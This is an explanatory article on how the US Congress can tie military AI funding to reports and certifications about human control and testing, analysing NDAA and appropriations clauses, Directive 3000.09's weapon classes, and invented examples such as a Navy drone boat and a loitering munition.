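# Tying military AI funding to reports on human control and testing

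## How Congress pays for military AI, and why it wants reports

The United States Congress decides each year how much the armed forces may spend and on what, and it often attaches conditions to the money. A funding condition is a clause in a law that allows money to be spent only if someone meets a stated requirement. Several bills before Congress in 2026 deal with weapons and other military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Funding conditions are one way to give the people who run these programmes a reason to follow the rules in such bills.

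Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that can find and strike targets without an operator steering it. Congress grants the money, but the same law forbids the Air Force to spend it until a named official reports to Congress that operators can stop the drone in flight and that the drone has passed its tests. Without the report, the Air Force cannot sign a contract with the manufacturer. This gives programme managers who would otherwise delay the report a reason to finish it.

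Congress often orders a report without tying money to it, but it can then be hard for outsiders to tell whether the Pentagon has complied. The defence act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, made up of senior officials who would write policy for advanced AI. *The NDAA*, a legal commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon may well have set it up on time, since the act did not require an announcement. But Senator Jim Banks had to write to the Secretary of Defense in March to ask for a staff briefing on the plans. If the act had withheld money until the Pentagon confirmed that the committee existed, the Pentagon would have had a financial reason to confirm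 it.

### From authorisation to contract

Money reaches a weapon in three legal steps, whose names sound more alike than they are.

When Congress authorises a programme, it creates or continues the programme, sets rules for it and recommends how much to spend. It does this for defence in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write. An authorisation does not release any money from the Treasury.

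Appropriating money lets an agency commit and spend it. This takes a separate bill, written by the defence subcommittees of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, opens by appropriating sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". It then lists the amount for each account, beginning with $56,052,343,000 for the pay, allowances and travel of active-duty soldiers.

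To obligate money is to commit the government legally to paying it, for example by signing a contract. The payment itself may come much later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly briefing, *Defense Readout* (2026), reports that by the end of fiscal 2026 the Pentagon had obligated $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion that a 2025 law had given it for defence. Under a typical funding condition, Congress has appropriated the money, but the department may not obligate it until the condition is met.

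The NDAA and the appropriations bill have different totals. Greenberg Traurig wrote in November that the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would each authorise about $1.14 trillion. The House appropriations bill provides $1.072 trillion. The NDAA also covers military construction and the Energy Department's nuclear programmes, which other appropriations bills fund. Most Pentagon reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, known in statute as the "congressional defense committees".

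### One drone programme's budget year

Sandpiper, an invented example, is a Navy programme for a drone boat that patrols harbours and can pick out and attack small craft by itself. The Navy wants to start it in fiscal 2027, the budget year that runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. In the budget request due in February, the president asks for $100 million for the programme.

Through the spring and early summer, the armed services committees work on the NDAA and authorise the full $100 million for Sandpiper. One member worries that nobody could call the boat back, and persuades colleagues to add a clause barring the Navy from obligating more than $40 million until its secretary certifies that operators can stop Sandpiper and that it has passed its tests. Such a clause is called a fence because it holds back money until a document arrives. Meanwhile, the appropriators write their own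 bill, which provides only $80 million. Only an appropriation releases money, so the Navy's limit is $80 million, and the fence holds back $40 million of that instead of $60 million of the authorised amount.

On 1 October neither bill is law. Congress has passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at the previous year's funding level. The actual resolution for fiscal 2027, which President Trump signed on 2 September 2026, runs to 11 December and bars the Pentagon from starting new projects. Sandpiper had no money last year, so it cannot begin. The fence has no effect either, because the bill containing it is not yet law. An older drone programme would meanwhile continue at last year's rate without having to produce a new certificate.

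Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December. In 2025 the House passed the compromise version on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). Full-year appropriations can take longer or never pass. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces operated under stopgap funding for the entire year, for the first time in their history. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists this among the reasons for a larger budget now.

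Suppose Sandpiper's appropriation passes in March. The Navy signs a first contract for $40 million, and the testers start work. In August the secretary certifies that the boat meets both requirements, and the Navy signs a second contract for the rest of the money. If the tests had gone badly, the secretary would have had to choose between losing months and signing a doubtful certificate.

Sandpiper's year also shows that a fence has an effect only if the clause is kept in the final act, the programme receives money that the clause covers, and the fenced share is large enough that withholding it would hurt the programme.

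### Why AI rules travel in the defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, according to Hindustan Times' *What is the new NDAA bill?* Few other bills are as sure to pass, so members try to add proposals that could not pass alone. Some of those proposals have had large effects. The Nunn-Lugar programme, a major effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA, Basumallik and colleagues note. The act for fiscal 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the act for fiscal 2026 did the same for certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. Many of them push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and others require it to write standards for testing and governing the AI it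 adopts.

The pattern has held this winter. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include three bills on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment in the final defence package. A year earlier, Congress dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the package after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

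Negotiators reconcile the House and Senate bills largely out of public view, and Eastland notes that the administration typically lobbies for last changes at this stage. A clause that would freeze Pentagon money has to survive these negotiations, and the Pentagon has a strong reason to want it removed.

### What brought the matter up in 2026

The Pentagon already has a policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the approvals when the military need is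 urgent. Legislators who want the standard to last even if the secretary or the department's views change therefore want it in statute.

A change of mind became easier to imagine on 9 January 2026, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that put speed first. It included the line "speed wins", and in it he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the memo with a section of the fiscal 2026 act that requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks AI poses. They expect that Congress will have to keep pressing the Pentagon if it wants this done properly.

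In February the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fell out publicly over contract terms. The dispute drew attention to contracts as a way for a supplier and the military to settle how the military uses a model. A contract is a limited safeguard because it binds only one supplier and one customer for as long as it runs, and Congress is not a party to it. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. A department that can choose among several vendors has less need to accept any one vendor's terms.

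Congress worked on the defence bills for fiscal 2027 over the same months. Basumallik and colleagues found provisions in them on autonomous weapons policy and buying AI. The House version would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The Pentagon has continued to act through memos. One published on 3 December set milestones for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the defence bill as doubtful.

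### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA 44 to 12, but the full House passed it on 22 July by only 216 to 212. The roll call in LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026) confirms the House count, though MeriTalk reported it as 219 to 206. Six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans voted against it.

AI had little to do with the narrow margin. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats objected above all to President Trump's war with Iran. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a contested voter-identification bill to the NDAA before sending it to the Senate. Senate Democrats had already blocked their own chamber's version on 14 July, when a motion to cut off debate on taking up the bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The provisions on military AI are held up by a dispute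 about something else, which is a drawback of putting them in a bill this large.

Appropriations have moved no faster. The House Appropriations Committee approved a defence bill on 24 June on a party-line vote of 34 to 27, but the full House had still not voted on it by mid-November. Senate Republicans released their draft in November. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, told reporters that month that he heard no one talking about finishing the annual bills, only about another stopgap into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

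Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

That leaves a few weeks for a deal. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, filed a motion on a shell bill that could carry a stopgap, the NDAA and other year-end business. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that he thought the text might come out that weekend. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) described lawmakers who feared that the NDAA could fail for the first time in decades, and appropriations leaders who disliked the idea of joining it to the stopgap. On 5 December Representative Joe Courtney, a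 Democrat, said that the stopgap would probably run into March, with exemptions for urgent defence programmes (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). Neither the NDAA nor the new stopgap was law on that date.

The hardest item in these talks is itself a limit on military spending. Senate Democrats led by Tammy Duckworth want to ban federal spending on "offensive" operations against Iran while allowing self-defence. The Republican senator John Kennedy dismissed the ban as "a fiction" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope* (2026), arguing that the administration classes everything it does against Iran as defensive. Chris Coons, a Democrat, also doubts that Congress could enforce such limits, but he argued in The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military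 action* that the obstacle is the president's constitutional power to defend the country. Kennedy's point applies directly to AI, because a clause requiring human control may restrain the Pentagon very little if the Pentagon decides what counts as human control.

Extra money for military AI may come through the same negotiations. Rounds wants supplemental defence funding to cover munitions, space systems and what he called "our AI funding shortfall".

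If no final NDAA becomes law by 3 January, both chambers' bills expire and Congress starts again under Democratic chairs. Adam Smith is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed the Senate one. Smith has promised more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials and wants to revive a subcommittee on oversight and investigations. The new majorities will also write the fiscal 2028 bills, starting from the budget request due in February. If a stopgap funding bill runs into March and repeats the present bar on starting new programmes, a programme like Sandpiper would have to wait until spring unless negotiators exempted it.

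## How a funding condition is written

The fence on Sandpiper would fit in one sentence, but its drafter has to decide which money it covers, what the Navy may not do with that money, what lifts the restriction, who has to sign, and when the restriction ends. A clause with a gap on any of these points can look as strict as a complete one.

### A Navy software clause, line by line

Section 233 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA is a useful clause to examine because it is short, it is law, and it concerns software for boats much like Sandpiper. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text in its entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 233*.

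The section opens with "None of the funds", so it holds back the whole sum. It applies to funds "authorized to be appropriated by this Act or otherwise made available". The words "authorized to be appropriated by this Act" refer to the sums the NDAA recommends. If the clause stopped there, the Navy could argue that it did not cover extra money from the appropriators or from a stopgap law. The words "or otherwise made available" cover that money too. The sums can be large. For the stopgap now under negotiation, the White House has requested $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

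Word order also affects how much money a condition covers. Section 1088 of Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which carries the text of the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027, covers amounts "authorized to be appropriated or otherwise made available by this Act". Because "by this Act" comes at the end, it applies to both "authorized to be appropriated" and "otherwise made available", so the clause covers less money than a nearly identical one with "by this Act" placed earlier.

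Section 233 also names no fiscal year, so it seems to cover money left over from earlier years, and perhaps later years' money as well, though the Navy could dispute that. Most clauses of this kind cover money for one stated year, so they leave out earlier years' money that is still available. Research money normally stays available for two years and procurement money for three.

Appropriators can write a condition into the paragraph for a single account. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill does this with the words "Provided, That of the funds appropriated under this heading", which it uses in one case to set aside $42,156,000 of the Army National Guard's personnel money for a partnership programme. A condition written this way would apply only to that account.

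Under section 233, the Navy may not use the money to "develop, procure, or operate" two of its own software products for unmanned vessels, the autonomy baseline manager and the common control system. If Congress had left out "operate", the Navy could have kept running software it already had. Including that verb matters more for AI than for a tank because installing finished software on another boat costs little, so a clause that covers only development and purchase can fail to cover deployment.

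The restriction applies separately to each "proposed unmanned surface vessel program", but the section does not define "proposed". The section also names only those two products, so the Navy could buy autonomy software from a company instead and send Congress nothing.

To free the money for a programme, the Secretary of the Navy has to give the congressional defense committees:

- the original schedule for the main deliverables, and the current one;
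- the original and current cost estimates, with the total funding so far;
- every report on tests and experiments, with a comparison to what industry offers;
- a market assessment by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms;
- an assessment that the programme is delivering new capabilities as fast and as well as industry does, or better.

Most of these are documents that the Navy can hand over regardless of their contents. A schedule showing a three-year delay satisfies the clause as well as one showing no delay. The assessment at the end of the list is stricter because its conclusion must be favourable. If companies are found to do the job better, the money stays frozen. The market assessment must also arrive "unaltered", so the Navy cannot edit it before Congress receives it. The same requirement would be worth including in any clause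 about AI test reports.

The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, must also validate that the programme meets the needs of its users. Congress thus wants an answer from both the Navy's uniformed side and its civilian head. The section does not define "validates" or require a signature.

The restriction sets no deadline, but it hardly needs one because all the money is frozen. It also has no waiver or end date, so it could outlast the concern that prompted it. A harder problem is that the Navy must show a programme is delivering new capabilities before it may spend anything on developing them. It may manage this for established software, but a new project could be unable to proceed. A clause about AI testing would have the same fault if it froze the money that pays for the tests.

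Three of the five items compare the Navy's software with industry's, and none of the five concerns an operator's ability to stop a boat. Section 233 is a precedent for the form of a condition on human control, because it freezes all the money for a piece of military autonomy software until certain documents arrive. But Congress imposed the freeze because of concerns about cost, schedule and competition.

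### From flat bans to travel money

A full hold like section 233 is one of several ways to write a condition, and S. 4784 contains most of the others.

A flat prohibition bars spending on something, and submitting a report does not lift the ban. Section 1088 would stop the Pentagon from spending money to send Afghans housed at Camp As Sayliyah, a US base in Qatar, back to Afghanistan. The secretary could waive the ban for people with adverse information on file, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Congress could bar spending on a particular kind of autonomous weapon in the same way. But a flat ban is a poor way to get a weapon tested properly, because the Pentagon gains nothing by doing the tests.

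A partial fence like Sandpiper's lets work continue while officials write the report, so it is easier to pass but easier to ignore.

Congress can ask for a certification instead of a report, so that a named official must vouch for a fact. Section 218 would let the Navy use only 75% of its money for Integrated Combat Systems until the secretary certifies that the service has installed and demonstrated a prototype data system on at least one destroyer. The prototype must include "a shipboard artificial intelligence data engine". The committee is using this condition to get AI onto ships faster. The secretary would certify only that the prototype was installed and demonstrated, so the certification would be true even if the software performed badly.

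Drafters also have to consider what happens if the official never signs. Under a normal fence the money stays frozen, so delay hurts the department. Section 353, by contrast, would ban certain internet-connected vehicles from military bases only once the Secretary of Defense certifies that the department has the staff and screening to enforce the ban. A secretary who disliked the ban could therefore delay it by not signing. As a partial remedy, the section requires a secretary who cannot certify to explain why to the armed services committees and give a timeline for the remaining steps, and to do so again at least every 180 days. For one group of vehicles, the first explanation is due by 1 July 2027.

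Some conditions also require the department to wait a set time after informing Congress before it acts. Under Section 723, before cutting services at a military hospital, the secretary would have to complete a review, certify to the armed services committees that it is complete, and discuss the plan with them at least a year ahead. The committees could not veto the cut, but they would have time to add a ban to the next NDAA.

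A gate blocks a step in a programme until a condition is met, no matter how much of the money has been spent. Section 133 would allow multiyear contracts for the F-15EX fighter only after the secretary certifies that the manufacturer can raise production enough to reach a fleet of at least 268 by 2035. For an autonomous weapon, the obvious places for a gate are before production and before fielding, because a fault in the controls can then affect more than tests.

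Finally, Congress can withhold an office's travel money and leave the programme's funding alone. This inconveniences senior officials and their staff without harming the weapon or its manufacturer. USVI News reported that the fiscal 2026 NDAA withheld part of Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees full, unedited video of its strikes on boats in the Caribbean. S. 4784 would again withhold travel money until the Pentagon provides strike video. That suggests the first hold did not get senators everything they wanted, although the new demand may also be aimed at later strikes.

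### The Senate's fences for fiscal 2027

About twenty section headings in S. 4784 refer to a limit on the availability or use of funds. Field (2026) compared the two chambers' bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and found that reporting duties and travel restrictions were especially common in the Senate's. She connects them with lawmakers' worry that the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers Congress gave it in recent years. The House bill would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements, so some of the Senate's funding limits may be dropped in negotiations. Senator Thune said on 3 December that the NDAA had "come together", according to Rosenberg and Rainey. The table shows six funding limits as the Senate Armed Services Committee reported them in June.

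| Section | Money it covers | Share usable at once | What releases the rest | Deadline in the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | Travel, Office of the Secretary of the Air Force | 60% | A report on buying airborne command posts, already required by the fiscal 2026 NDAA | None |
| 216 | Test instruments in shipping containers, for use on crewed ships | 75% | A report on using unmanned systems to collect test data at sea | None |
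| 217 | Travel, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 90% | A briefing from the Directed Energy Working Group, required by the fiscal 2017 NDAA | None |
| 219 | Travel, the same under secretary | 85% | A strategy and plan required by the fiscal 2023 NDAA, and a report on wargaming and simulation | None |
| 354 | Travel, Office of the Secretary of Defense | 25% | Seven separate actions | None, but updates on travel spending every 30 days |
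| 802 | Travel, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 95% | A report on the Pentagon's main route for buying software | 90 days after enactment |

Five of the six conditions withhold travel money, mostly to obtain documents that Congress has already requested. The wargaming report in section 219, for example, dates from a request in a 2022 Senate committee report. Such a request does not bind the Pentagon as a statute does, but the funding condition gives it legal consequences four years later.

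Sections 217 and 219 both limit the same office's travel money, and the limits overlap instead of adding up. Until the Pentagon delivers both items in section 219, the office can use only 85% of the money, so section 217's 90% limit has no additional effect. After that, the 90% limit applies until the directed-energy briefing takes place.

Section 216 is the only one of the six that withholds programme money. The under secretary's report must include a plan for making unmanned systems the main way to collect test data at sea, and must name the older or container-based programmes that the Pentagon would cut or merge to pay for it. The section withholds money from those same container-based programmes, which gives their managers conflicting incentives. They want the report finished to get their last 25%, but it may recommend closing their programmes.

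The harshest of the six, section 354, would leave Hegseth's office a quarter of its travel money. To get any of the rest, he would have to deliver all seven items the section lists, including unredacted investigations into civilian harm from three strikes in Yemen and one on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, the strike videos, and a report on allied support for Ukraine. The Pentagon's comptroller would have to report every 30 days how much travel money was available and how much the office had used, so the committees could see when it was nearing the limit. None of the other five sections has a similar reporting requirement.

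Section 802 has the closest link to AI because it concerns how the Pentagon buys software, including software for weapons. It holds back only 5% of the funds it covers, and the operative text releases that money as soon as a report on the buying process arrives, whether or not the Pentagon has revised anything. The heading, however, describes the limit as pending both the report "and revisions of" the process.

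### When a fence starts to matter

A percentage alone gives little idea of how much pressure a fence creates. Suppose a programme has $400 million for the year and commits it evenly, at about $33 million a month. If Congress fences 25%, or $100 million, until a report arrives, the programme can keep signing contracts until it has committed the other $300 million at the end of month nine. If the report was due at the end of month three, the department can deliver it five months late, at the end of month eight, without delaying the programme.

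If Congress holds back a share *f* of a programme's money for the year and the programme spends at a steady rate, the available money runs out after 12 × (1 − *f*) months.

| Share held back | Limit reached after | Longest free delay for a report due at the end of month three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 7.8 months |
| 25% | 9 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 3 months |
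| 75% | 3 months | None |

With 75% of the money held back, the rest runs out after three months, on the day the report is due. A full hold would stop the programme immediately and delay it by three months even if the report came on time. To give a department a reason to meet the deadline without penalising it when it does, Congress would have to hold back the share of the money that the programme expects to use after that date. For an early deadline that share is very large, and few of the holds in S. 4784 are close to that size.

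Late enactment weakens the fences further. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025), eleven weeks into the fiscal year. If he signed this year's on the same date, the section 802 report would be due on 18 March 2027. At an even rate of spending, the under secretary's office would not reach 95% of its travel money until about 12 September. The report could therefore be almost six months late before the office had to cut travel. That money normally expires on 30 September, so an office that never delivered the report would lose about two and a half weeks of travel. Under section 354, by contrast, Hegseth's office would reach its limit at the end of December, about two weeks after the signing.

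In practice, programmes seldom spend evenly over the year. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in November that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. According to Greenberg Traurig, the share was about 97% by the end of September 2026. If both are right, the Pentagon committed nearly half the money in a few months at the end of the fiscal year. A 25% fence could leave a programme with this spending pattern unaffected for most of the year.

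A large early contract has the opposite effect. Suppose the $400 million programme spends $10 million a month on staff and testing and plans to sign a $280 million production contract at the start of month five. It has used $40 million by then, so the contract would take it to $320 million, over the $300 million limit. The department can then delay for only one month without consequence, instead of six. But the programme manager can split the contract, signing for $200 million in month five and leaving the other $80 million for later. That brings the total to $240 million, and the $60 million left under the limit covers staff and testing until the end of month ten.

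Congress can prevent this by forbidding new production contracts until the report arrives, instead of capping a percentage. The manager then cannot sign for even part of the work in month five, but staff and testers can keep working. The clause must also cover changes to existing contracts, or the manager could add the production work to one of them. This is a familiar way to buy weapons. Section 801 of S. 4784, for example, would expressly let the services buy 19 kinds of munitions and related equipment through "modifications or extensions to any existing contract".

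### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration, not taken from a bill. It supposes that the Navy has built and tested a few Sandpiper boats and wants to start producing them in fiscal 2028. It blocks production and deployment until the boats are certified, so the pace of spending makes no difference, and it leaves testing money unrestricted so that the Navy can do the tests needed for certification. The test report comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office oversees testing under realistic conditions. As in section 233, the Navy may not alter what another office has written, and as in section 353, a secretary who cannot certify has to explain why. The clause has no waiver, so in an emergency the Navy would have to go back to Congress.

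> **Sec. X. Conditions on producing and deploying Sandpiper (illustration)**
>
> (a) The Secretary of the Navy may not use money from this Act or any other law to award, extend or modify a contract for producing Sandpiper, or to operate the vessel outside a test range, until 30 days after the congressional defense committees receive the certification in subsection (b).
>
> (b) The Secretary shall personally sign a certification that Sandpiper passed operational tests of the software version the Navy intends to deploy, and that operators stopped the vessel and its weapons on command in those tests. The Secretary shall attach the unaltered test report of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.
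>
> (c) Subsection (a) does not restrict spending on development, testing or safety repairs.
>
> (d) If the committees have not received the certification by March 1, 2028, the Secretary shall explain the delay to them in writing, give a date for each remaining step, and update the explanation every 60 days.
>
> (e) This section expires on September 30, 2030.

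## What a report on human control would have to show

The model clause for Sandpiper requires evidence of only one thing about human control, that operators stopped the boat and its weapons on command. Operators might manage that on a quiet test range but fail in a crowded harbour or lose radio contact with the boat. Directive 3000.09 is the obvious starting point for a fuller list of requirements, and several of the 2026 bills borrow its wording.

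### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system.

A weapon's class depends on what its operator does, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, and not on how advanced its technology is:

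- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles belong here.

A stop button therefore does not take a weapon out of the autonomous class. The classification does depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. If an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, even though the operator chose the model.

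### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must give their approval at each of the directive's two reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the review before fielding.

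Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone, if they engage "materiel targets" (equipment). Those protecting bases and crewed ships or vehicles must also be intended to intercept sudden or massed attacks. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt as well.

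The Navy might try to use one of these exemptions to skip both reviews, by describing Sandpiper as an operator-supervised boat that protects a naval base from fast attack craft. A critic could answer that a small craft with people aboard is more than a materiel target, and that patrolling a harbour is different from intercepting an attack. The directive calls for a written determination whenever a programme relies on an exemption, but does not require anyone to send it to the three officials. Congress could ask for a copy with the report.

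At the first review the officials have only a design and some plans to examine. They verify that:

- the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon would finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator;
- the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the service has test plans and a preliminary legal review.

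The weapon has been built by the second review, and the standard of proof is higher. The controls, tactics and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, and tests must show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does not behave as intended. The legal review must also be complete.

The list for the second review does not repeat the limits on time and area or the risks to non-targets. The directive's general testing rules still cover the limits, so reviewers may well look at them again. But if Congress asked only for proof that the officials had approved fielding, it would get no direct answer on either point. The public would probably learn even less, since a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After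 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)).

Both reviews also check AI weapons against the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early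 stage. Still, readers would learn little about how operators control a weapon from a report that only declares it consistent with the plan.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require a person to control each shot. A commander who studies an area, sets limits and orders a launch may satisfy it even if nobody is watching when the weapon strikes.

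The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it has never required a "human in the loop," although officials and journalists often use the phrase. Before the 2023 revision, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that those words appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy (CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

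"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This is a problem for Congress because an official could use the word to certify almost any weapon. The same sentence could describe a missile that an operator aims at one ship or a drone that hunts for targets on its own for an hour, and a reader could not tell which the official meant.

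The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

### Six items a reader could check

A report is more useful if it describes what people can do with the weapon and leaves readers to decide whether that is enough. The table lists six items to ask for. Some come from the directive, and others come from the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June that adopts much of the directive and adds to it.

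| Item | Where it comes from | What documents can show | What only observation can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of time, area and target type | Directive for time and area; HALO Act adds a set of targets | The limits in the software and in the launch order | Whether commanders choose limits that suit the place and mission |
| A working way to stop the system | Directive and HALO Act | The stop command and what it shuts down | Whether crews notice a mistake and stop the weapon in time |
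| Operator training | Directive; HALO Act adds quarterly reviews | Course content and certificates | Whether crews can predict what the weapon will do |
| Records of target selection | HALO Act | A sample log and where the system stores it | Whether crews enter their own decisions and reasons |
| A named responsible commander | HALO Act | A name and a signed order | Whether that officer really makes the decision |
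| Behaviour when communications fail | HALO Act; the directive lists lost communications only as a cause of failure | The response in the software | Whether crews plan for it before launch |

The directive calls for technology that relevant staff can audit, but it does not explicitly require a record of each target selection. It also calls for everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to act with care and within the law, but does not require one officer to answer for a given attack.

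The HALO Act requires this, but it defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system. That officer could be a four-star general who does not know about the mission. A report would be more informative if it named the post that approves each launch.

### A munition that loses its radio link

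Suppose the Army is buying a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Before launch, an operator sets a search area of 20 by 20 kilometres, a flight time of 90 minutes and one type of target, the radar vehicle that guides an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. A radio link lets the operator watch the video and call off an attack. Jamming cuts the link 25 minutes into the flight, and the munition keeps searching on its own for up to 65 more minutes.

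The report should first give the weapon's class. Here the munition is autonomous, because the operator chose a type of vehicle. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator had picked out one particular vehicle or group of vehicles. Because it is also searching for targets to attack, not defending a base or a ship, it needs both senior reviews.

The Army might still dispute this. The directive counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the targets they selected. That description is fair if scouts have just seen a single radar battery in a small area and the munition will arrive within minutes. It is far less convincing for a search of 400 square kilometres that lasts over an hour, but the Army could still argue that it applies, because the directive sets no maximum area or time. Congress could decide for itself if the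 report gave the search area and time.

Design documents can show that the munition will stay within its area and time limits, although jamming that cuts the radio might also confuse its navigation. The documents cannot show that those limits were sensible, because a radar vehicle may have parked beside a hospital since the operator last saw the area, and nobody can take that into account after the link fails.

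Operators can stop the munition only while the link works, and perhaps not always then. Suppose the dive takes 20 seconds. The video arrives two seconds late, the operator needs ten seconds to recognise a mistake, and the command takes three seconds to send and carry out. That leaves five seconds to spare. An operator watching four munitions at once might need 20 seconds to notice the mistake, which is too long. Testers would have to put ordinary crews at the controls, stage attacks on wrong targets without warning them, and count how many they stop, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how quickly people react.

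A training certificate shows only that an operator took the course. An examiner could check whether the operator understands the weapon by asking, before a test flight, what the munition will do if the link fails, and then comparing the answer with what happens.

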